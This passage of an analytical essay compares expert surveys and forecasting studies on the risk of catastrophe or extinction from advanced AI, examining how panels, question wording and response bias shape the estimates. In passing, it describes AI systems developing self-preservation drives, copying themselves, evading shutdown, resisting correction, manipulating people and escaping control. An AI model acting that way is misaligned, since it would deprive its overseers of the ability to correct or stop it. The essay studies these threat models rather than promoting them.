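The institute also asked about catastrophes of the same size from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI, which leaves about 5% for all other causes. Under slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. Combined with the 2% estimate for AI in that scenario, this implies a total of about 7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. This suggests that experts don't expect rapid AI progress to make the world noticeably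 safer from other disasters, for example by helping to stop pandemics. The calculation is rough, because medians from different questions may not be consistent with each other.

Some forecasts depended less on the scenario. The median expert expected losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress was slow, and to $70 billion, about 50% more, if it was rapid. Experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if progress was rapid. When not given a scenario, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same.

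These forecasts cover only harms, so we can't tell from them alone whether rapid progress makes neutral outcomes less likely or good ones. In the next round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the possible benefits of rapid progress include more than a million fewer deaths from diseases that people can't yet eradicate, and a ten-year increase in life expectancy. The same panel therefore associated rapid progress with both a larger risk of mass death and much longer lives. This is close to what we would expect if more capable AI shifts probability from neutral outcomes towards both very good and very bad ones.

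These forecasts don't rate the overall outcome, though. A ten-year gain in life expectancy is an amount and 10% is a probability, and nobody has converted either into a share for "extremely good" or "more or less neutral". The institute's title also separates health and wealth from happiness, which many people would want to include in a good outcome. LEAP asked a broader question for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in which the panel assessed AI's overall impact on the United States over the next twenty years. If the institute asked its panel that question once for slow progress and once for rapid progress, the result would come close to the missing survey.

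### What the 23% figure meant

LEAP asked its panel what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. It did not ask for the probability of each scenario, but *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's announcement of the project, originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030.

The two can differ widely. Imagine an expert who gives a 10% chance to unmistakably rapid progress, in which case 90% of the panel would choose "rapid". She gives a 90% chance to something slower, but thinks that about 16% of the panel would call even that "rapid", since people read the descriptions differently. The share she expects is

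$$0.10 \times 90\% + 0.90 \times 16\% \approx 23\%$$

although her probability of unmistakably rapid progress is only 10%. Another expert might be sure that AI will end up somewhere between moderate and rapid, and that exactly 23% of the panel will round upwards. His answer is 23% as well, and he gives no chance at all to a future in which most of the panel chooses "rapid".

The pseudonymous forum writer titotal raised the problem with the institute in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. According to a summary under the post, titotal recommended asking directly for the probability of each level of progress, and adding questions to separate experts' beliefs about AI from their beliefs about the panel's judgement. The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

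The mistake doesn't affect the catastrophe forecasts in the table, because each is the risk if a given scenario happens, however likely that scenario is. It would affect an overall risk calculated by combining them. The rapid scenario would contribute 2.3 percentage points to the overall risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if rapid progress had a 23% chance of happening, but only one point if it had a 10% chance.

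### The Cybernews poll of October 2026

Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October, asking about AI in general and about AI that improves itself. All of the respondents had written or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, some of which were preprints. The poll appears to allow another comparison of the same people's answers about weaker and stronger systems.

Playtech reports that 48.5% expected AI to have a very good or fairly good effect on humanity in the long term, while 19.4% expected a somewhat negative effect and 9.7% an extremely negative one. The remaining 22.4% presumably chose a neutral answer or gave no opinion. Cybernews also asked how plausible it was that a system capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 30.4% said "very plausible", 33.3% "somewhat plausible" and 7.8% "not at all plausible".

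29% expected AI to be bad for humanity overall, while 64% thought a major risk from self-improving AI at least somewhat plausible. The first question was about what people expect on the whole and the second was about whether a danger is believable, so the gap doesn't show that twice as many researchers are pessimistic once they think about a more powerful system. Someone who gives a wonderful future an 80% chance and a disaster 20% can consistently answer "very good" to the first and "very plausible" to the second.

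At least 12 of the 103 respondents both expected a good effect and found the risk at least somewhat plausible. The percentages correspond to about 50 people who gave the first answer and 65 who gave the second, for a total of 115 answers. The number who gave both could be much higher, but the press accounts don't include the overlap.

The question about self-improvement also doesn't let respondents report benefits, so a researcher who thinks that self-improving AI would probably cure most diseases, and might also be dangerous, can report only the danger. It covers five years, while the other question is about the long term. A respondent might therefore consider self-improving AI extremely dangerous and still answer "not at all plausible", because they don't expect it to exist by 2031. About 26% said that AI could already improve itself in this sense, so for them the question about self-improvement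 was hardly about a stronger system.

Cybernews asked about AGI and superintelligence separately, but the reported questions about them concern whether and when each will exist. It defined superintelligence as a system that considerably surpasses the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields. Only 5.9% of respondents thought superintelligence already existed, while 22.3% thought AGI did. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than half believed AGI would require a scientific breakthrough, and 69.6% believed superintelligence would. Respondents distinguished between the two, but the question about AI's long-term effect on humanity mentions neither.

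Many of the dangers they worried about wouldn't require a superhuman machine either. Alliancy reports that 37.9% named malicious use, such as cyberattacks, disinformation or biological weapons, as the main danger of the next ten years. Another 28.2% chose structural effects, such as economic upheaval and the concentration of power in a few companies. More than four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or higher, and they could have had either kind of disaster in mind.

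## The reasons experts give

Two experts can both give an AI catastrophe a 10% chance for different reasons. One may fear software that escapes its makers' control, and the other a dictator who uses obedient software for surveillance and war. If a pollster asked both to assume a much more powerful system, the first would have an obvious reason to raise her estimate, but the second might think the system no more likely to fall into the wrong hands. So we need experts' reasons as well as their estimates to judge whether superintelligence would divide them more than human-level AI does. Three studies report some of these reasons.

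### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and about one in eleven worked on AI safety. The survey defined AGI as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a much more demanding definition than most surveys use.

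Field drew nine opinions from interviews with AI researchers and asked how far respondents agreed with each. These are seven of them, slightly shortened:

| Opinion | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% |
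| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Existing methods of machine learning can produce AGI | 27% |

The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls the "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent" views. People with the first view tended to see future AIs as tools that we can turn off, to think that others exaggerate the risks, and to want AGI sooner. People with the second tended to expect AIs to have drives for self-preservation and to take catastrophic risks more seriously. The clusters overlapped. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

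Someone who thinks of AI as a tool would see a superintelligence as a very good tool whose effects depend on who uses it, while someone who thinks of AI as an agent with its own aims would expect greater ability to make it harder to stop. Asking both to assume superintelligence could therefore push their views further apart. This is a prediction based on the survey, since Field didn't ask anyone to compare two levels of AI.

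Field also tested whether respondents knew terms from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Another was "scalable oversight", the search for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, which 23% knew well or fairly well. Of that 23%, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the other respondents. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

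The evidence that unfamiliarity leads to low concern is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23. Field concludes that the link between unfamiliarity and low concern is strong, but that correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. The answers of a few safety researchers might also account for most of the correlation. Their nine average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so the group probably had only seven people, who were far more worried than everyone else. If those seven knew the concept well and the others had typically just heard of it, they alone would create a correlation of roughly −0.2. Concern may also lead to familiarity, because people who worry about AI have a reason to read about it.

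An experiment in the same survey is also evidence against ignorance as the main explanation. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. But five minutes of reading teaches people little, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per text.

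### Debate that changed few minds

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months answering questions about threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament had four stages and rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

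The groups ended far apart on AI. These are their median probabilities by 2100:

| Group | AI catastrophe | Human extinction due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give these figures in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute's report on its follow-up study. They add that the experts gave higher estimates for every cause of extinction the tournament covered, but that the difference was largest for AI. Neither group persuaded the other much, although the two often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

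The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters' and experts' answers to 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds that the two groups did about equally well overall. Short-term accuracy therefore gives us no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk. Even if one group had done better, skill at forecasting events three years ahead may not extend to 2100.

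Critics of the tournament suspected that the participants hadn't argued properly. The blogger Scott Alexander thought many of them had never encountered the case for AI risk before and could not absorb it by debating it alongside a dozen other questions. For the follow-up, Rosenberg and colleagues therefore brought together only 22 people, for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were "skeptics" from the tournament who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were "concerned" safety researchers and generalists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, had recommended many of them.

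The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants spent a median of 31. The two groups argued on a forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's position. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them questioned AI risk specialists in three long sessions.

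| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The table shows estimates of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined as extinction or an almost total collapse lasting at least a million years. After two months, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the other group. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants for their disagreement, so the gap's persistence matters rather than its size, which doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

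Even the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because the response of governments and the public to AI had become much more serious that spring. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. One moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover", in which people might survive without being in charge.

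Misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock very well either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the three best arguments on each side, both groups described the other side's case much as its own members did. Some still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them.

### Two long chains

The sceptics mainly argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong within a few decades. Somebody has to build a superintelligence, it has to acquire harmful aims, every safeguard has to fail, and the machine then has to kill people in even the most remote places. "Extinction or near-extinction is really hard", wrote a participant whom the researchers call James.

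Several concerned participants reversed the argument. In their view, *survival* requires many things to go right: researchers have to solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), companies have to resist commercial pressure, and rival states have to cooperate. One of them, Yael, summed up the sceptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that it happens only if every step on a list happens, and her own as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive".

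This matters a great deal for the numbers. Suppose that an outcome needs ten independent steps and that each is 80% likely. The whole chain then has a probability of

$$0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$$

If a forecaster thinks extinction requires ten independent steps, each 80% likely, the chance of extinction is about 11%. If another forecaster thinks survival requires ten such steps, the chance of extinction is about 89%. Real steps aren't independent, since an AI clever enough to defeat one safeguard can probably defeat the next, but much of the difference between the estimates still comes from which outcome each forecaster thinks needs explaining.

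Rosenberg and colleagues trace that choice to more general beliefs. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species that wiped out many large animals. The two groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics doubted that an argument with many theoretical steps could support a forecast, and one of them, Gus, objected to "risk assessments based on thought experiments not evidence".

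Some steps in the sceptics' chain concern what the machine can do, and others concern what goals it would have. If a pollster told the sceptics to assume superintelligence, they could drop most of the steps about ability. With five steps left instead of ten, their estimate would rise from 11% to 33%. Few steps in the concerned group's chain become more likely when the machine is stronger, so that group's estimate would stay high. On this reasoning, assuming a stronger system should narrow the gap between the groups by raising the sceptics' estimate.

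### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups' views closer together. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated how likely each participant must think a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

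The most useful question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". Take Blake, a sceptic, who put catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, who put it at 22.9%. They started 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators report these abilities, Blake would say 0.22% and Yael 30.5%, a gap of 30.3 points. If they don't, the gap would be 19.2 points. Blake thought such a finding 15% likely and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combine into about 22%. The gap they should expect is then roughly

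$$0.22 \times 30.3 + 0.78 \times 19.2 \approx 21.6$$

So answering one of the best questions in the study would, on average, remove only about a twentieth of Yael and Blake's disagreement. That reduction would come from Yael, who would worry less if the dangerous abilities did not appear. If they did appear, the two would disagree more than before.

Sceptics with such low estimates should expect that little will persuade them. A consistent forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of her possible future ones. If she says 0.1% today, there can be at most a 10% chance that she will later say 1% or more.

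Before 2030, each group would learn most from people like themselves changing their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think peers have this influence mostly because people expect trusted colleagues to have good reasons for changing their minds, and less because of pressure to conform.

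The same forecasts allow a rough test of whether stronger AI divides opinion. The table gives each group's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, with and without four signs of highly capable AI. The first three signs would appear by 2030 and the last by 2070.

| Event | Concerned, if it happens | Sceptical, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptical, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
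| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1.0% | 22.8% | 0.10% |
| AI creates and deploys new AI software by itself | 30% | 0.21% | 20.7% | 0.10% |
| The computing needed to match the best result on a leading benchmark falls 100-fold in a month | 32% | 0.30% | 23.1% | 0.10% |
| The economy grows by more than 15% in a year | 26% | 0.50% | 19.8% | 0.10% |

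In all four rows, the groups' estimates are further apart in percentage points if the event happens, but closer as a ratio. For example, the gap is about 30 points if AI writes AI and about 21 if it doesn't, while the concerned estimate is 143 times the sceptical one if AI writes AI and 207 times if it doesn't. After a finding of dangerous abilities, the ratio falls from 228 to 25.

Whether stronger AI divides these people more therefore depends on the scale. Percentage points are better for comparing how many deaths each group expects, and ratios are better for comparing how surprised each group would be by a catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked their questions on a logarithmic scale, which is closer to ratios. They considered a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Surveys with a five-outcome question average the raw percentages, so a similar panel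 would look more divided in them.

The pattern doesn't hold for every sign of progress. The concerned group's median would be 20% if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and 24% if it didn't, so solving them would bring the groups closer on both scales. The figures are medians of only eleven people in each group, some of whom spent no more than ten minutes on a question. Some of these events would also be evidence of fast progress or weak safeguards, as well as of strong AI.

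### Why stronger systems might divide opinion more

Greater power enlarges both benefits and harms, and this alone can push people apart. Suppose that AI's effect is worth $+L$ if things go well and $-L$ if they go badly, and that an expert thinks the chance of its going well is $q$. She then expects

$$L\,q - L\,(1-q) = L\,(2q-1)$$

An optimist with $q$ = 70% expects $0.4L$, and a pessimist with $q$ = 30% expects $-0.4L$. If a stronger machine doubles $L$, the gap between their expectations doubles, even though neither has changed their odds. Each one's own uncertainty also doubles, so disagreement still accounts for the same share of the total spread, and in that sense the experts are no more polarised.

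Some participants reasoned this way about benefits and harms. One commented that large economic gains from AI could be a good sign, because they would show that the systems are aligned well enough to be useful, or a bad sign, because they would show how capable the systems have become. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel likewise linked rapid progress with both a greater risk of mass death and longer lives. But both groups in the table above thought catastrophe more likely if AI became more capable.

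If neutral outcomes also become less plausible, the people who expected them may not all move to the same side. The 2011 link between late dates and neutral answers is weak evidence that neutral outcomes would become less plausible. Field's results suggest that only some neutral answers would disappear. The 42% who thought AGI too far away to worry about could no longer give that reason if told to assume AGI exists, but the 37% who expected tools without goals could keep theirs. Dean, a sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, thought it highly probable that a superintelligence itself would be "neutral or human-positive". None of the three studies asked neutral respondents which way they would move.

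Mistakes with a very strong system may also be irreversible. Imagine that engineers release twenty generations of advanced AI, and that one expert puts the chance of serious failure at 1% per generation and another at 10%. If people can repair each failure, the two expect 99% and 90% of the releases to go well, which is hardly a quarrel. If the first failure is final, the chance of getting through all twenty is 82% for the first expert and 12% for the second:

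$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82 \qquad 0.90^{20} \approx 0.12$$

The difference has grown from nine points to seventy, which seems to describe part of the real argument. Sceptics such as James expected "very good but not perfect guardrails" to help a lot, which makes sense if people can learn from the failures that get past them. Riley, a concerned participant, thought that AI systems would very probably have no use for humanity unless developers steered them towards a "very narrow and delicate target". If narrowly missing that target is as bad as missing it widely, good but imperfect guardrails are much less reassuring.

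### Why they might divide it less

People who accept the assumption may agree after all. Someone who dismisses AI risk because they think superintelligence is centuries away can still believe that an uncontrolled one would be unstoppable. James said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd century or later, when AI would have had time to become far more capable, go wrong and act on it. Another sceptic expected that AIs "could (and likely will) eventually have massive power".

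The best evidence for this is a survey that Rosenberg and colleagues added at a participant's suggestion. It covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including extinction, the loss of half of humanity, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median probability that AI would cause at least one of these was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. The two groups nearly agreed about the millennium, although their estimates for this century differed by a factor of more than 150. They disagreed about timing, with the concerned group expecting most of the danger before 2100 and the sceptics spreading it fairly evenly over the whole period.

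Both the period and the list of disasters changed, so we can't be sure which brought the groups together. Another question in the study suggests that the period mattered a good deal. Participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. This category is broader than existential catastrophe, but the medians were still 32% and 1%, so including less severe disasters didn't close the gap when the deadline stayed the same. Including lower well-being might have made more difference, because sceptics who doubt that AI would kill billions may find it easier to imagine AI making life miserable.

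The sceptics and the concerned group made almost the same forecast about AI's capabilities but drew very different conclusions about its danger. Both thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. Some sceptics explained that such a system would still lack physical abilities, or that a "long tail" of tasks would continue to need people.

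A different hope is that more capable systems would understand human aims better. On this view, a superintelligence would know what people meant, whereas clumsy software does what they literally ask. If everyone found this convincing, estimates would all shift towards good outcomes. The sceptics didn't quite make this argument, but some came close. Dean expected good behaviour partly because of a superintelligence's "inherent qualities", and Claire thought benevolence "*just* as possible/probable" as malevolence.

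The concerned participants replied with arguments about motives. They argued that a system can understand what people want and still pursue something else, and that by instrumental convergence it would then have reasons to resist correction. Understanding people well would also help it manipulate them. One of Field's respondents, who was not an alarmist, wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal", meaning that a system can have a lot of one without the other. This undermines both sides' arguments, because it gives no reason to expect a more intelligent machine either to rebel or to care about people. As long as experts disagree about whether understanding brings goodwill, more capable systems will reassure those who believe it does and frighten the others.

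### Whether it will exist and whether anyone can control it

Published opinions about AI vary along similar lines. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 conference paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts them into three groups. Believers in "dominance" expect superintelligence soon and think its builders will control it, which would let the first country or company to build it overpower everyone else. Believers in "extinction" expect it about as soon but think humanity will lose control of it. Believers in "replacement" expect AI to take over many human jobs without ending civilisation or overturning the political order, and most of them expect slower progress.

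The authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and Conjecture, an AI company concerned with safety, so they are not neutral judges of the extinction doctrine. They write that "virtually all experts" who consider superintelligence feasible soon agree that people could not control it without first solving alignment, but they cite no survey for this. Their paper interprets statements by well-known people, which does not show how many experts hold each doctrine.

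It does show clearly how much depends on two questions, whether superintelligence will exist and whether anyone can control it. Here are four imaginary experts, whose overall chance of losing control is the product of their answers to the two questions:

| Expert | Superintelligence exists | Loss of control if it exists | Overall chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 40% |
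| 2 | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 4 | 50% | 10% | 5% |

Overall, the first two experts are 35 points apart, and so are the last two. When a survey asks them to assume superintelligence, the first two agree, while the gap between the last two grows to 70 points. A stronger assumption can therefore unite or divide a panel, depending on whether its members disagree about if superintelligence will arrive or about what its effects would be.

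In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the concerned and sceptical groups agreed that AI would outperform people in nearly all cognitive work by 2100, so assuming such AI exists would remove hardly any of their disagreement. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Assuming AI that powerful would remove a large difference of opinion, and the thousand-year estimates suggest that less disagreement would remain.

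The concerned group's forecast depends heavily on whether developers can align AI in time. If experts of the group's choosing agreed by 2030 that someone had found a theoretical solution to alignment, the group's median estimate of the probability of catastrophe would fall from 25% to 2%. The sceptics' median would stay at 0.1%, so the gap between the two groups would shrink from about 25 percentage points to about 2.

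Sceptics also have reasons that don't fit either question. Some of Field's respondents doubt that superintelligence will exist, at least by present methods. One wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!", and another complained that people who extend trends on a graph forget that progress can level off. But a third said that large language models (systems like ChatGPT, trained on text) have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives", which is a claim about AI's goals. In the other study, Ike saw no convincing argument that a superintelligence would decide to eliminate or subjugate humanity. So Ike could accept that superintelligence is coming and that nobody will control it, without expecting a disaster.

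The three doctrines also don't match the options in the five-outcome question. Amadori and colleagues count essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, as examples of replacement because the political and economic order survives in the futures they describe. But the boldest predictions under that doctrine include curing most diseases and doubling the human lifespan, which many people would call extremely good. Elsewhere, the paper cites Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe, so one person can hold parts of several doctrines.

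Dominance by one country is even harder to place on a scale from good to bad. An American and a Chinese expert might agree that the first country to build a superintelligence will control it and rule the world. If both expect that country to be the United States, one may call the outcome extremely good and the other extremely bad.

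## How far the surveys can be compared

Experts in one survey may give more extreme answers than experts in another because they assumed more capable AI. But the surveys may also differ in whom they invited, how well the respondents represented that group, how the question was worded or how the answers were summarised. Some of these differences affect results by more than the eight percentage points between the LEAP panel's forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 under slow and rapid AI progress.

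### Who is asked

Four polls with similar questions about human extinction or a permanent loss of human power got very different answers:

| Group | Date | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, within 100 years | October 2023 | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI researchers, no time limit | December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| Safety leaders, before 2100 | February 2026 | 25% | 34.1% |
| Audience at Harvard, before the talk | March 2026 | 40–60% | 50.5% |

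The safety leaders are 59 people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security and agreed to share their answers publicly. The summit is a small meeting for people who lead work on AI safety and on reducing other threats to humanity. Few people who think AI is harmless would be invited or want to go, so the group's high estimates are to be expected.

The leaders also answered a broader question, about extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause. Including causes other than AI probably explains little of the gap, because the median expert on the LEAP panel attributed only about 5 percentage points of risk by 2100 to them, even for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity. The word "disempowerment" may matter more, because AI Impacts asks about disempowerment that is "similarly permanent and severe" to extinction, while the summit's question had no such limit. One leader put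 the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

The Harvard audience was even more worried. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled people at a talk by Soares about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 89 who answered both before and after the talk, about half worked outside academia, and only ten called themselves experts on the arguments about AI risk. Before the talk, those who had read a lot about the subject gave much the same estimates as those who had read little. So the audience's high initial estimates probably have more to do with who goes to a talk with that title than with what they knew.

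The Harvard question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Imagine someone who puts the risk at 50% if nobody intervenes and 10% if governments do, and who thinks intervention 60% likely. She would answer 50% at Harvard. Without the assumption, she would answer

$$0.4 \times 50\% + 0.6 \times 10\% = 26\%$$

which is close to the safety leaders' median. One clause about politics could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between the two groups.

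After about an hour of talk and discussion, the audience's mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Attendees who had known little about the arguments raised theirs by 12 points on average. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Either way, answers to conference polls, such as those of 2009 and 2011, may partly reflect what people have just heard.

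### Who answers

According to Grace and colleagues, 17% of the researchers AI Impacts invited responded in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Portfolio gives a rate of 10% for December 2024. These rates are ordinary for a large survey of specialists, but the results could be considerably biased if researchers' opinions affect whether they take part.

Katja Grace answers the main criticisms in AI Impacts' FAQ, including the concern that unworried researchers might quit when they reach the questions about extinction. In 2023, however, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. She calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if all the missing answers came from the least worried people.

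Another criticism is that worried people are more eager to take part. Grace thinks this is probably true of AI safety researchers, but only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The invitation described the topic vaguely as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50, which should attract people with no strong views. Among respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median probability of extinction or a similar loss of power was 5%, the same as among all respondents.

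That is good evidence that the median isn't explained by worried people being keener to take part. It is weaker evidence about people at the other end, who may refuse because they think the subject is silly or harmful. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

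A modest bias could still change a headline. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Respondents were 15% of those invited, so the share among everyone invited would fall to half if 48.6% of the others held that view:

$$0.15 \times 57.8\% + 0.85 \times 48.6\% \approx 50\%$$

A nine-point difference between those who replied and those who didn't would be enough to remove the majority, and none of AI Impacts' checks rules out a difference that small. But whether the true share was 50% or 58% would hardly matter for policy, and Grace claims only that a massive bias is unlikely.

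Grace and colleagues compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Such gaps affect the results only if the groups answer differently. Academics and people in industry both gave a median of 5% on the extinction question. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they were about a tenth of the researchers. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and they gave a higher median, 10%. Their underrepresentation probably made respondents look slightly less worried than researchers in the field overall.

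These checks can't cover researchers who were never on the invitation list, probably including many at the leading AI companies. Comparing academia with industry doesn't solve this, because most people in industry work for other companies. We don't know whether the omission raises or lowers the surveys' estimates of risk. Employees of the leading companies may know about dangers that outsiders don't, but people who think the work is very dangerous may avoid such jobs.

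Self-selection is a further problem for surveys that are openly about risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 international experts, warns that specialists who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more concerned than experts in general. If so, differences between such a panel's answers and those of AI Impacts' respondents would partly reflect how the experts were invited.

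### How the question is worded

In 2023, Grace and colleagues approached the arrival of human-level AI in several ways. The answers range from 17 years to 93:

| What respondents estimated | Years from 2023 to a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| HLMI: the year by which it reaches a given probability | 17 |
| HLMI: the probability that it exists by a given year | 34 |
| HLMI: both versions combined | 24 |
| Full automation of all occupations: both versions combined | 93 |

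The 17-year difference between answers to the two versions of the HLMI question is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts used both versions each time, so the difference doesn't undermine that shift. But Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, so the comparable AI Impacts figure is 2040 (17 years from 2023), not the usual headline figure of 2047.

The gap between HLMI and full automation, which sound like nearly the same event, was even larger, at 69 years in 2023. According to Portfolio, it was 56 years in December 2024, when the date for full automation was 2098. Two differences in the questionnaire may contribute to the gap. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before estimating the date of full automation, respondents also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to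 be automated, which would make full automation seem harder.

Some respondents may also have misread the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by researchers, says that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both questions. Busy researchers who spent only about a quarter of an hour on the survey could have made the same mistake.

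The confusion also affects the five-outcome question, which assumes HLMI. If respondents imagine a machine that still can't do some jobs, their answers are about a weaker system than the one officially defined.

#### Listed options

The probabilities people give also depend on which answers are listed. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a list of reasons why a car might not start and asked how likely each was. When they removed some reasons from the list, people should have moved all the probability of those reasons to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. Later experiments found that people who are unsure tend to give the listed options closer to equal probabilities.

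With five options, an equal share is 20%. With a yes-or-no question, it is 50%. This might explain the gap in 2023 between the means for "extremely bad" (9%) and for the general extinction question (16.2%). Suppose that 24% of respondents have no idea and split their probability equally, while the others give an average of 5.5% both times. The two means would then be

$$0.24 \times 20\% + 0.76 \times 5.5\% \approx 9\%$$

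$$0.24 \times 50\% + 0.76 \times 5.5\% \approx 16.2\%$$

I chose these numbers to fit, and other explanations would fit too, but the example shows that the format alone could produce the gap.

Differences between forecasts for human-level AI and superintelligence may partly reflect uncertainty, because people know less about superintelligence. A respondent might give "neutral" 40% and each extreme 10% for human-level AI, then give each of the five outcomes 20% for superintelligence because she has no idea what to expect. Her neutral share halves and her total for the extremes doubles, which could be misread as a belief that stronger machines would have larger effects.

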